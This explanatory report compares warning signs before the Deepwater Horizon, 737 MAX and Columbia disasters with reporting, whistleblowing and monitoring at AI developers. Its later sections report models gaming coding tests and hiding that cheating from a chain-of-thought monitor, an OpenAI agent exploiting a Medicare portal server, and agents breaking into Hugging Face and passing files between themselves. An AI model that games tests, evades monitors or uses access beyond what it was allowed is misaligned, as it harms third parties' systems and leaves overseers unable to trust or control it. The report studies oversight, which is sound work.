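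The day before, on April 17, Guide had emailed a warning of his own to his boss, David Sims. He wrote that there had been so many last-minute changes that BP's representatives on the rig were at their wits' end, and he quoted their phrase, "flying by the seat of our pants". EE World's *BP manager testifies at trial over Gulf oil spill* reported that he told Sims the operation would not succeed if it continued this way. He also asked what authority he still had now that BP had separated engineering from operations.

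The forum post *BP Deepwater Horizon "Dancing to the Village People" email* takes its title from Sims's reply, in which he wrote that he was about to leave for dance practice and would talk later. The joke has made the reply notorious, but Sims also answered the question. He told Guide that operational decisions were Guide's to make, and that the two of them could take any engineering dispute to another manager. He thought some late changes were unavoidable because nobody could have foreseen the state of the well.

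Guide's email reached someone who could have stopped the work, and Guide could have paused it himself. But he asked for clearer authority and fewer changes, and blamed part of the chaos on "paranoia from engineering leadership". He did not say that oil or gas might enter the well. Sims could reasonably have read the email as a complaint from a tired manager near the end of a long job. Supervisors probably get similar complaints on many wells that are finished safely. The email would have been a better warning if either man had asked which safety check the latest changes affected.

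### Letters and resignations at AI developers

Most of the messages from AI developers' staff that outsiders can read are public protests. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time. He listed security, monitoring and preparedness among the subjects that needed more attention. He did not describe what anyone inside the company had said about a particular model.

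The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June 2024. Its 13 signatories were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous. They asked for safe ways to take concerns to company boards, regulators and independent experts. The request was specific, but it concerned how employees could report a danger and did not describe one.

The protests have since grown, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier." No company can dismiss the concern as one person's grievance, but the signatures are not independent observations, because everyone signed the same text and some may have signed because colleagues did. The letter also addresses the pace of the whole industry, so it doesn't help distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

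Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Giving up money makes it more credible that he believed his warning, but it doesn't make the warning easier to check. Anthropic's managers could not have tested it on one model, as Boeing could have tested MCAS with a false sensor reading.

These protests have no obvious equivalent at Boeing, where Edward Pierson took his concerns about the factory to managers and the board before he took them to Congress. A public letter could mean that employees feel free to speak, or that they have given up on raising concerns internally. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the internal messages.

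### The messages that outsiders rarely see

A few specific internal warnings have become public. In 2023, after a hacker had gained access to an internal OpenAI discussion forum, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent a memo to the company's board, which could order a remedy. He argued that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, the New York Times reported in July 2024. OpenAI disagreed with his account of its security. It dismissed him in 2024 but said the memo was not the reason.

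In late 2023, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, built on an OpenAI model, could produce violent and sexual pictures. He urged Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI and kept the product available. In 2024 he made his concerns public in letters to US senators and the Federal Trade Commission. Anyone could check his claim by entering the same prompts, which made it more useful than a general claim that Microsoft was careless.

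In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for its independent directors in 2023. In it, he accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a "consistent pattern of lying". The directors dismissed Altman that November, but he returned within days. Sutskever's complaint was about a person's conduct, and it had a larger immediate effect than any of the technical messages from Boeing, NASA or BP.

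Meta's internal messages are a closer match to the 2015 sensor question at Boeing. In January 2026 Reuters reported on messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. Two years earlier Ravi Sinha, the company's head of child safety policy, had objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that played characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of safety, agreed with him. According to other messages, staff had pushed for parental controls and executives had refused. Meta said the state had selected the messages to give a misleading picture. This is possible, since a plaintiff has good reason to leave out reassuring messages.

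Sinha's email concerned one feature, gave a reason and reached senior colleagues, so AI developers have at least a partial counterpart to the engineers' specific warnings. Outsiders can't tell how many such warnings exist or how often managers respond to them properly, because companies rarely publish a question that an engineer asked and a colleague answered well. Sinha's email became public two years after he wrote it, because a state had sued. The question about the 737 MAX's single sensor took almost four years to become public, and by then Congress was investigating two crashes.

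## Fear of reporting and the surveys that recorded it

Emails and messages record only the concerns that people were willing to write down. If staff expect to be punished for reporting bad news, they report less of it, and every other kind of warning sign becomes less reliable.

Suppose five technicians notice the same fault and each decides independently whether to report it. If each has an 80% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 3,000. If fear lowers each person's chance to 20%, the fault goes unreported about a third of the time. Fear can also make a worsening record look like an improving one. If staff report 30 of 40 incidents one year and 25 of 50 the next, managers see a one-sixth drop even though incidents rose by a quarter.

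Managers can use anonymous surveys to ask staff whether they would report a problem, which managers can't learn by counting the reports they receive. It helps if an outside firm runs the survey and asks several groups the same questions, so that managers can see which group stands out. However, the most frightened people may not trust a promise of anonymity, and even when a survey suggests that staff are holding something back, it doesn't show what.

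### The survey on Deepwater Horizon

Transocean, the owner of Deepwater Horizon, commissioned a review of safety culture in its North American division after four fatal accidents, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Safety culture means the shared beliefs and habits that affect how people in an organisation treat danger. Lloyd's Register, the British risk-management company that carried out the review, told Energy Voice that Transocean had hired it in November 2009.

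The review covered Transocean's Houston headquarters and four rigs in the Gulf of Mexico, and hundreds of employees took part. Two inspectors visited Deepwater Horizon from March 12 to 16, 2010, five weeks before the blowout. They held focus groups and individual interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of a New York Times story.

*Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (Urbina, 2010), a New York Times story, first made the survey public that July. Workers had told the inspectors that they often saw unsafe behaviour, and some thought that drilling took priority over maintenance. The official account is in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's final report. Other outlets, including the World Socialist Web Site (2010), relayed the newspaper's reporting, and their figures on fear of reporting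 do not match the commission's.

| Account | Share | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Spill Commission | 46% | Deepwater Horizon crew who thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations |
| Energy Voice | About 54% | Deepwater Horizon workers who expressed such fears |
| Energy Voice | 43% | Workers on all four rigs who expressed such fears |
| World Socialist Web Site | About half | Workers who felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal |

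The commission's figure is the most reliable because the commission cited the survey itself. The two figures for Deepwater Horizon, 46% and 54%, add up to 100%, so someone may have mistaken the share who did not report fear for the share who did. That would fit the statement that about half felt able to report without reprisal, although nobody appears to have published a correction.

The 46% is the share of respondents who thought some of their colleagues were afraid, not the share who were afraid themselves. One well-known case of a worker losing his job could have led dozens of people to give that answer.

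The sample was small as well. If 40 people answered and they were a random sample of a large workforce, the 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.15

The true share could then plausibly lie between 31% and 61%. The margin shrinks when the sample includes much of the workforce. Transocean had 79 employees aboard on the day of the explosion. If they had been its entire workforce on the rig, the margin would fall to about 11 points, but offshore crews work in rotation, so the full workforce was larger and the margin was probably between 11 and 15 points. The inspectors also may not have chosen people at random, which would add an error that no formula can estimate.

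The survey therefore can't show that workers on Deepwater Horizon were more fearful than those on the other rigs. If 40 people answered on each rig and 43% was the average for all four, the other three averaged 42% using the commission's figure for Deepwater Horizon, or 39% using Energy Voice's. The gap is then 4 or 15 points, both within the margin of error of about 18 points. If Energy Voice's account also reversed the 43%, workers on Deepwater Horizon were less fearful than average.

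### The favourable findings

Lloyd's Register judged Deepwater Horizon "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action on problems that the rig's own managers could fix. More than 97% felt encouraged to suggest safety improvements, according to Eblin Group's *Fear Kills*, a consultant's blog post quoting the New York Times.

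Workers who feared reprisals could still have given these answers, because suggesting a better handrail carries little risk, while admitting a mistake might get a worker fired. The crew trusted their supervisors on board but felt they had little influence over the division or the company, and the fears they described were largely of managers on land. Energy Voice reported that nearly 40% of workers on the four rigs said the company usually investigated problems to find someone to blame. *For BP and Transocean, Signs of Deadly Errors Preceded Explosion* (Behreandt, 2010) describes a Deepwater Horizon worker who wrote that he was terrified of dropping anything from a height because he might be fired, even though barriers kept everyone out of the area below.

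Fear had apparently already made another source of information unreliable. Transocean's START programme asked crews to record safe and unsafe behaviour, but workers often entered false data, the World Socialist Web Site reported, citing the newspaper's account. False entries can be more reassuring than none, so a manager on shore who relied on them would have known less about the rig than if the programme had not existed.

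The Chemical Safety Board objected that Lloyd's Register had measured what the crew believed more than what they did. Workers said, for example, that Transocean's THINK process for planning jobs was sound and helped them work safely, but the board found that Transocean had not properly carried out its planning and risk-management processes at Macondo. Lloyd's Register had itself warned that crews probably believed they knew all the hazards when they did not. Their answers to a questionnaire could not reveal dangers that none of them had recognised.

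That limitation matters more at Macondo than fear of reporting does. On the evening of April 20, people on the rig openly discussed the pressure readings that should have led them to judge the negative-pressure test a failure. Investigators did not report that anyone had recognised the failure and kept quiet for fear of punishment.

It is also unclear whether the findings reached Transocean's managers in time. Workers answered the survey before the blowout, but the divisional summary that the Chemical Safety Board cites is dated July 2, 2010, more than ten weeks after it. Managers may have heard the results earlier. If they did not, the survey meets the first requirement for a warning sign, that it was recorded beforehand, but not the second, that someone able to act had received it.

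A year after the disaster, the US Coast Guard condemned Transocean's "poor safety culture", according to *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011). The Coast Guard had evidence about maintenance and training that an opinion survey could not supply, but its investigators also knew that the rig had sunk, which may have influenced their judgment. Even after the disaster, an expert in the litigation over the spill concluded in October 2011 that BP had created a well-developed safety culture. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board pointed out that she had not assessed whether BP followed its own risk policies at Macondo.

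### The blame culture in the North Sea

Transocean's managers had received an earlier warning about fear. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sent inspectors to four of the company's North Sea rigs in 2009. According to TIME (2010), they interviewed about 150 workers and managers, and the regulator gave Transocean its report in February 2010, two months before the blowout. The inspectors described the company's culture as one of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". On more than one rig, workers complained of bullying, harassment and intimidation by offshore managers.

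According to the British safety magazine SHP, the inspectors also said that some workers avoided risky jobs in case they made a mistake and lost their position, and that some incidents went unreported because of how managers were likely to respond. This is stronger evidence than the 46% figure from Deepwater Horizon because it concerns what people did as well as what they thought their colleagues felt.

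The regulator had been curious about large differences in the rigs' accident records. Over two years, the number of reported incidents ranged from 0 on one rig to 15 on another, according to *Transocean* (2010), an article by a law firm that represents injured offshore workers. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. But the rig with no reports could have been the safest of the four or the one where people were most afraid to report, and the regulator could not tell which from the count alone.

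The inspectors were also convinced that senior managers were committed to safety. They praised the company's training and noted that many workers stayed for years. The regulator issued no enforcement notices. Transocean said it was building a culture of trust and respect, and its UK managing director, Paul King, denied to members of parliament that managers had bullied safety representatives, according to SHP's *Rig explosion caused by complex sequence of failures by multiple parties*.

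The North Sea report meets the first two tests for a warning sign more clearly than the Gulf survey does, but it did not single out the rig that failed. The inspectors had not visited Deepwater Horizon, and none of the four North Sea rigs blew out.

### Seven years without a lost-time injury

In response to publicity about the survey, a Transocean spokesperson said Deepwater Horizon had gone seven consecutive years without a major environmental event or a lost-time incident, meaning an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* quotes the spokesperson.

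The record was probably mostly real, since a broken leg is hard to hide on a rig. But fear can lower the count slightly, when an injured worker decides to carry on or a supervisor gives him work he can do sitting down. Managers also have a financial incentive to keep the count low. Transocean awarded its top managers bonuses for their safety record in the year of the disaster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

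Even an honest injury count would have been a poor measure of blowout risk. Falls and crushed fingers have different causes from a loss of well control, and a crew can prevent such injuries for years while its defences against a blowout deteriorate. Before the Texas City explosion, BP had also mistakenly used injury rates to judge the risk of a major accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the Deepwater Horizon crew judged the rig's safety by its lost-time record, so the good injury figures may also have made their survey answers more favourable.

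### Pressure at Boeing and the FAA

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had these results before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, and a whistleblower later gave them to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

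This survey is a better warning sign than Transocean's because Boeing's managers had it four months before certification and nearly two years before the first crash. It also covered ARs, whose job was to object. An AR who won't report pressure may not report a design problem either, and the FAA relied on ARs for much of what it knew about the aircraft.

But the figures do not explain why the ARs who knew about the slow simulator reaction failed to tell the FAA, because the committee's account does not establish that they were afraid. "Undue pressure" could also mean anything from a threat to an unwelcome deadline. Boeing would have learned more by asking which decisions the pressure had affected.

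The FAA had a similar problem among its own staff. In a draft survey report from February 2020 on the agency's aviation safety organisation, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as a reason why employees did not report safety issues, and 49% gave the belief that nobody would address their concerns. A manager's promise not to punish anyone would remove only the first reason. The survey came too late to warn of either crash, and respondents knew that Congress was investigating their agency.

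Congress then ordered an independent panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel interviewed more than 250 people, reviewed seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of documents, and reported in February 2024. It found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently, and that staff were confused about which reporting system to use. Boeing had changed how it supervised the employees who acted for the FAA, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and temporary layoffs.

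The experts published their report seven weeks after the Alaska Airlines accident that January, but they had done most of their work before it. The findings suggest that the fear recorded in the 2016 survey had not disappeared after two crashes and several years of reform.

### Fear in organisations without a disaster

Many organisations that never suffer a disaster get similar answers. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's 2018 database covers staff surveys from 630 American hospitals. On average, only 47% of answers were favourable when staff rated whether their hospital responded to mistakes without punishing people. When the US government asks its employees whether they could disclose a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal, typically only about six in ten say they could.

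These percentages aren't directly comparable with Transocean's or Boeing's because the survey questions differed. Hospitals also make fatal mistakes, though these usually kill one patient at a time. But if around half of the staff in hundreds of ordinary hospitals doubt that they can safely admit an error, a figure of 46% is about as likely on a rig that is safe as on one heading for a blowout, so it barely changes the estimated chance of a blowout.

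Surveys are more useful for comparing similar workplaces. In 2014 Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes compared survey answers from 63 American nuclear power sites with the plants' safety performance. Sites with better answers tended to perform better, although the relationship was modest. It may also have arisen because trouble at a plant made its staff more critical. None of these plants had a major accident, so the study shows only that surveys can give some information about smaller problems.

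A manager should therefore worry less about a high level of fear than about a team where fear is rising or much higher than elsewhere. Even then, a survey can only help the manager decide where to look. The next step would be to compare the team's reports with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak up, such as maintenance records or automatic logs.

### Reporting channels at AI developers

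No frontier AI developer appears to have published a survey of whether its staff fear reporting safety problems, so outsiders have no counterpart to the Transocean and Boeing surveys. Some developers may well have the figures, since companies of this size commonly survey their employees. Outsiders can still examine the rules on speaking out, which show what an employee risks but not how many are afraid.

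The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's former exit terms. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. They could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

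These terms applied to people who were leaving, but they could also have silenced those who stayed, because employees expect to leave eventually. The terms are firmer evidence than a survey in one respect, because anyone can read a contract, but they do not show how many people kept a safety concern to themselves.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024. It gives staff several ways to report a problem, including an anonymous hotline, and prohibits retaliation. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. A written policy is weak evidence by itself, since BP and Transocean had many good policies. It is useful mainly because an employee or a court can hold the company to it.

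California has since put part of this into law through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly.

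That last duty obliges a company to pass concerns upwards, which addresses a weakness that contributed to all three failures. But the act defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its special protections also exclude most engineers, because assessing such risks is not their job. The Boeing engineer who asked about relying on a single sensor might not have qualified for protection under an equivalent rule. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report something illegal.

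The European Commission's AI Office opened its own channel for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to an AI developer can use it, anonymously and in any official EU language. EU rules against retaliation have covered such reports since August 2026, although they may offer little protection to an employee in San Francisco.

Together these rules are a partial counterpart to the reporting systems in aviation and offshore drilling. Little public evidence shows that anyone has used them. The European Commission does not appear to have published figures, and California's attorney general does not have to publish anonymised information about employees' reports until 2027. That information will need the same caution as the North Sea rigs' accident records. If a developer's staff file no reports, they may have seen nothing dangerous,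 or they may have been afraid to report what they saw.

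## Alarms that did not work and faults disclosed late

People can report a fault only if they know about it, and they often rely on an alarm to tell them. An alarm's silence suggests that nothing is wrong, so a dead alarm is worse than none if people believe it works and would otherwise have checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor fails on one flight in 1,000 and a working alarm catches 99% of the failures. When that alarm is silent, the chance that the sensor has failed is about one in 100,000. If the alarm is dead, the chance is still one in 1,000, but pilots who trust the alarm will think a failure is 100 times less likely than it is. Pilots without an alarm would know that they had to compare the instruments themselves.

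If a company knows an alarm doesn't work and doesn't tell users, its silence is a warning sign about the company, separate from what the fault shows about the equipment. Telling users usually costs far less than a repair, and a company that withholds an inexpensive warning about a minor fault may also withhold one about a serious fault.

### The AOA Disagree alert

The 737 MAX had an alert, AOA Disagree, that was supposed to tell pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors conflicted. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it should have appeared on the flight display when the readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert had been standard on 737s since 2006. Airlines could also buy an AOA indicator, a dial that showed the angle itself. Boeing and Rockwell Collins, the supplier that wrote the software, changed their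 minds about whether the alert should depend on the dial.

| Date | What happened | Did the alert need the optional dial? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | A joint review produced a Boeing requirement linking the two | Yes |
| June 2014 | Collins noticed that its detailed requirements did not mention a link, and asked Boeing | Unclear |
| November 2014 | Boeing answered that the alert should work without the dial | No |
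| January to April 2015 | Collins delivered software that followed this answer | No |
| July 2015 | Collins changed the software to fix another fault, and Boeing accepted it | Yes |

The other fault was that the alert could appear while a flag showed that the sensor data were invalid, which made comparing the two sides meaningless. Collins fixed this by making the software show the alert only when the dial was on display, which also disabled the alert on every aircraft without the dial. Boeing retested the software, found that the original problem was gone and closed the report on July 29, 2015. Regression testing is meant to catch such side effects, but apparently nobody checked whether the alert still worked on an aircraft without the dial. More than 80% of the aircraft Boeing delivered before the Lion Air crash had no dial.

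Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. Its engineers, pilots and other specialists reviewed it and concluded that the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe. They decided to delay the fix until a software update planned for 2020, when a larger version of the MAX was due to enter service. An authorized representative (AR) agreed on the FAA's behalf. Boeing kept delivering aircraft, and by November 2018 about 200 of the roughly 250 in service had no working alert.

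In October 2017 a Boeing employee argued for sending airlines a bulletin to let pilots "know what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a more routine notice, because the company did not consider the fault a safety issue and pilots had no procedure to follow. Boeing wrote the notice but never sent it. In August 2018, a year after discovering the fault, it gave Lion Air an operations manual that pictured the alert and described when it would appear.

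Boeing told the FAA about the fault only after Lion Air flight 610 crashed. On November 6, 2018, it sent airlines a bulletin that listed the alert among the signs of a bad sensor, with a note in brackets that this applied if the aircraft had the optional dial. A careful reader could have inferred that the alert did not work on aircraft without the dial. Boeing explained the fault publicly in May 2019, after press reports, and blamed its supplier's software, although Boeing had tested and accepted that software.

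### Would the alert have prevented either crash?

Boeing argued that the alert gave pilots supplementary information they did not need for safe flight. It pointed them to other instruments and did not itself call for any action. The FAA accepted much of this. Its review board found in February 2019 that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe. But Dan Elwell, then the agency's acting head, wrote in July 2019 that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX Boeing built, whether or not safety required it.

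The alert would probably have been most useful the day before the Lion Air crash. The replacement sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, about twice the difference needed to trigger the alert, so a working alert should have appeared on the flight to Jakarta. The captain reported other warnings to maintenance staff after landing. If he had also reported that the two AOA sensors disagreed, mechanics would have had good reason to examine the new one before the aircraft flew again. Boeing's defence overlooks this use of the alert, which could have helped mechanics find the fault even though it required no action from pilots.

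The alert would have shown the crew of flight 610 that the sensors disagreed, but not that software the pilots had never heard of was pushing the nose down as a result. Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of an alert reduced the crew's awareness of the situation, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused the crash.

A working alert would probably not have saved the Ethiopian aircraft. Its sensor failed just after take-off, so the alert could not have prompted an inspection after an earlier flight. The crew also identified the problem without the alert.

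Boeing's decision to postpone the repair is easier to defend than its failure to tell customers. The repair needed new software and FAA approval, whereas Boeing had already written the notice and only had to send it. John Hamilton, the chief engineer of its airliner division, told Congress he was "not sure why we didn't notify the customers". The postponement is a weak warning sign, since manufacturers often put off minor repairs. Manufacturers probably much more rarely keep issuing manuals that describe an alert they know does not work, though nobody has counted such cases.

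### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

Gas and fire detectors on Deepwater Horizon sent signals to a panel on the bridge, and a general alarm could warn everyone on board. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified in July 2010 that the crew had "inhibited" the general alarm. A detector would still light up the panel, but the alarm would not sound unless somebody on the bridge triggered it. Williams said he had learned that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night.

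Transocean replied that the arrangement was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. It said the detectors had been in good condition and nobody had bypassed them. It cited an inspection that April that found none inhibited except those being serviced. But the U.S. Coast Guard found that some gas detectors were bypassed or not working at the time of the explosions. It relied on Williams's account that this was standard practice.

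A manual alarm can be a reasonable choice, because people learn to ignore an alarm that keeps waking them for nothing, and someone on the bridge can judge whether a single detector is faulty. But that person needs to know when to act. The bridge crew had no training or procedure for deciding when gas alarms called for an emergency shutdown of the engines, and the detectors were not set to start one automatically. The bridge received several gas alarms, but nobody stopped the engines, which could ignite gas drawn in from outside. The second, more violent explosion began in or next to an engine room and cut all electrical power. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed that explosion.

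The missing shutdown therefore probably mattered more than the silent general alarm. The 11 men who died were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, and the drilling crew were already fighting the blowout, so they would have learned little from a general alarm. It could have given people elsewhere on the rig more time.

The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown system meant to cut power if flammable gas might enter an enclosed area. Williams testified that a colleague had told him the system had been bypassed for five years and that Transocean's whole fleet did the same. If so, the bypass was a clear case of normalization of deviance, but it would have been little help in predicting which rig would fail, because the other rigs had it too.

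### Columbia's launch cameras

NASA used cameras on the ground to look for damage during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, five of the camera sites were meant to track the shuttle as it climbed, but two could not have seen the foam strike on Columbia. Of the other three, one lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus because its lens was badly maintained, and the third showed only the top of the left wing. The board thought that cuts to the budget and camera staff had gradually weakened NASA's ability to film launches. Camera problems had also hampered the Challenger investigation 17 years earlier.

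Unlike the fault in the AOA alert, the fault in these cameras was obvious because the film was blurred. The day after launch, staff saw that they could not tell where the foam had hit, which is partly why Bob Page asked for military images. A clear view of the strike would have given the engineers firmer evidence when they asked for those images.

The shuttle's foam record was also less complete than it looked, because pictures were missing. Even with the cameras on the orbiter, NASA had no image good enough to check the left bipod ramp on 41 of the first 113 flights, some of which launched at night. Those flights were not evidence that the foam had stayed on. NASA did not require its tracking cameras to be working before a launch. The board recommended such a requirement and said NASA should have at least three useful views of the shuttle's ascent.

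### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

AI developers use a newer kind of alarm called chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and another model reads this text for signs of unwanted behaviour. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks, for example by making a test program quit before it could report a failure. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught about 60% of the cheating, while one that could also read its reasoning caught about 95%.

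The researchers then penalised the model in training whenever the monitor found cheating in its reasoning. The model largely stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat. Anyone who watched only the monitor would have concluded that the training had worked. A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete without such training. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time.

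When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. This partly parallels the AOA alert because a safeguard had become less reliable, but OpenAI disclosed the weakness at release instead of leaving users to assume that nothing had changed. Releasing the model could still be reasonable if other safeguards made up for the weaker one, just as Boeing could reasonably postpone a repair.

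How much the change matters depends on what the monitor misses. If a monitor goes from missing 5% of misbehaviour to missing 20%, it still catches most cases but misses four times as many as before. Outsiders can rarely measure this, because OpenAI has generally shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged developers to measure how well people can monitor each model's reasoning and to publish the results. Repeated measurements would show whether the monitor was failing before anyone had to depend on it.

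### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was slower to disclose what one of its agents had done in Australia. In June 2026, during an internal evaluation, the company had an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models research public spending on medicines. The agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

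The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. This happened early on June 19 in Canberra (June 18 in the United States). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the direct effects as minor.

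TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that 84 days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's notice to the Australian government. For about the first eight weeks, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, detected it. OpenAI found the incident on August 11 or 12, in a review of billions of agent runs that it had begun after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It took another four weeks to tell anyone in the government.

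ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed those four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was sensible, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But the weakness in the portal remained open meanwhile, and anyone else could have found it. A provisional warning in August would have let Services Australia start its own checks.

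OpenAI sent the notice by email at 2:42 a.m. Canberra time on September 10, to a public inbox for tips about security flaws. Researchers who notice a weakness would normally report it this way, but it was a strange choice for a company whose own agent had exploited the flaw. Staff at Services Australia did not see the email for almost 36 hours and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The government was slow too, but OpenAI could have avoided much of that delay by phoning a senior official.

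OpenAI had a chance to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the incident by then. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of the Australian parliament in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

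### What OpenAI had to report

No specific duty seems to have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. Companies could decide whether to disclose a break-in by one of their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. New Australian laws required firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the government might create a matching duty for AI companies whose products break into other people's systems. OpenAI took four weeks, nearly ten times the 72-hour limit. Australia's privacy law also requires organisations to report some losses of personal information, but nobody has found that the agent obtained any.

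Reporting rules elsewhere probably did not cover the incident either, in which an agent read internal files on an Australian statistics server. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the term mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

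It is less certain whether OpenAI broke Australia's computer crime laws. HeadTopics wrote that the agent had not broken any current law, but also that the federal police had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not settle the question. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

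The Australian government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on November 10. The government called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" but had not published the full review by the start of December, so outsiders could not see its findings on the four-week delay. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government planned to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a regulator able to fine companies that do not report incidents quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome a reporting duty.

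OpenAI's delay closely resembles Boeing's, although Boeing took about 15 months to tell the FAA and airlines about the alert that did not work. In both cases staff had a dated record of the problem and could easily have warned the people affected. It is less clear whether late disclosure is a sign of a careless AI developer, because OpenAI found the Medicare incident by searching its old records, and a developer that never searched would have had no incident to disclose. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) described the review's proposal to give legal protection to companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, which partly addresses this problem. Such protection would encourage developers to report the incidents they find, but they would still have to search for them.

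## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI found the Medicare incident while searching its records after a more serious one. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for the agents' actions from April onwards and describes what its staff noticed at the time. No other AI incident has as full a public record of its warning signs.

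On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described how the agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Their investigation did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's response, so the account of who noticed what comes mostly from OpenAI's own statements.

### Notes on a shared server

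The agents that OpenAI trains and tests in sandboxes often need to install software, so the company gave them access to an internal server that stored it. Many of the agents shared a login, and any of these could leave a file on the server for another to find.

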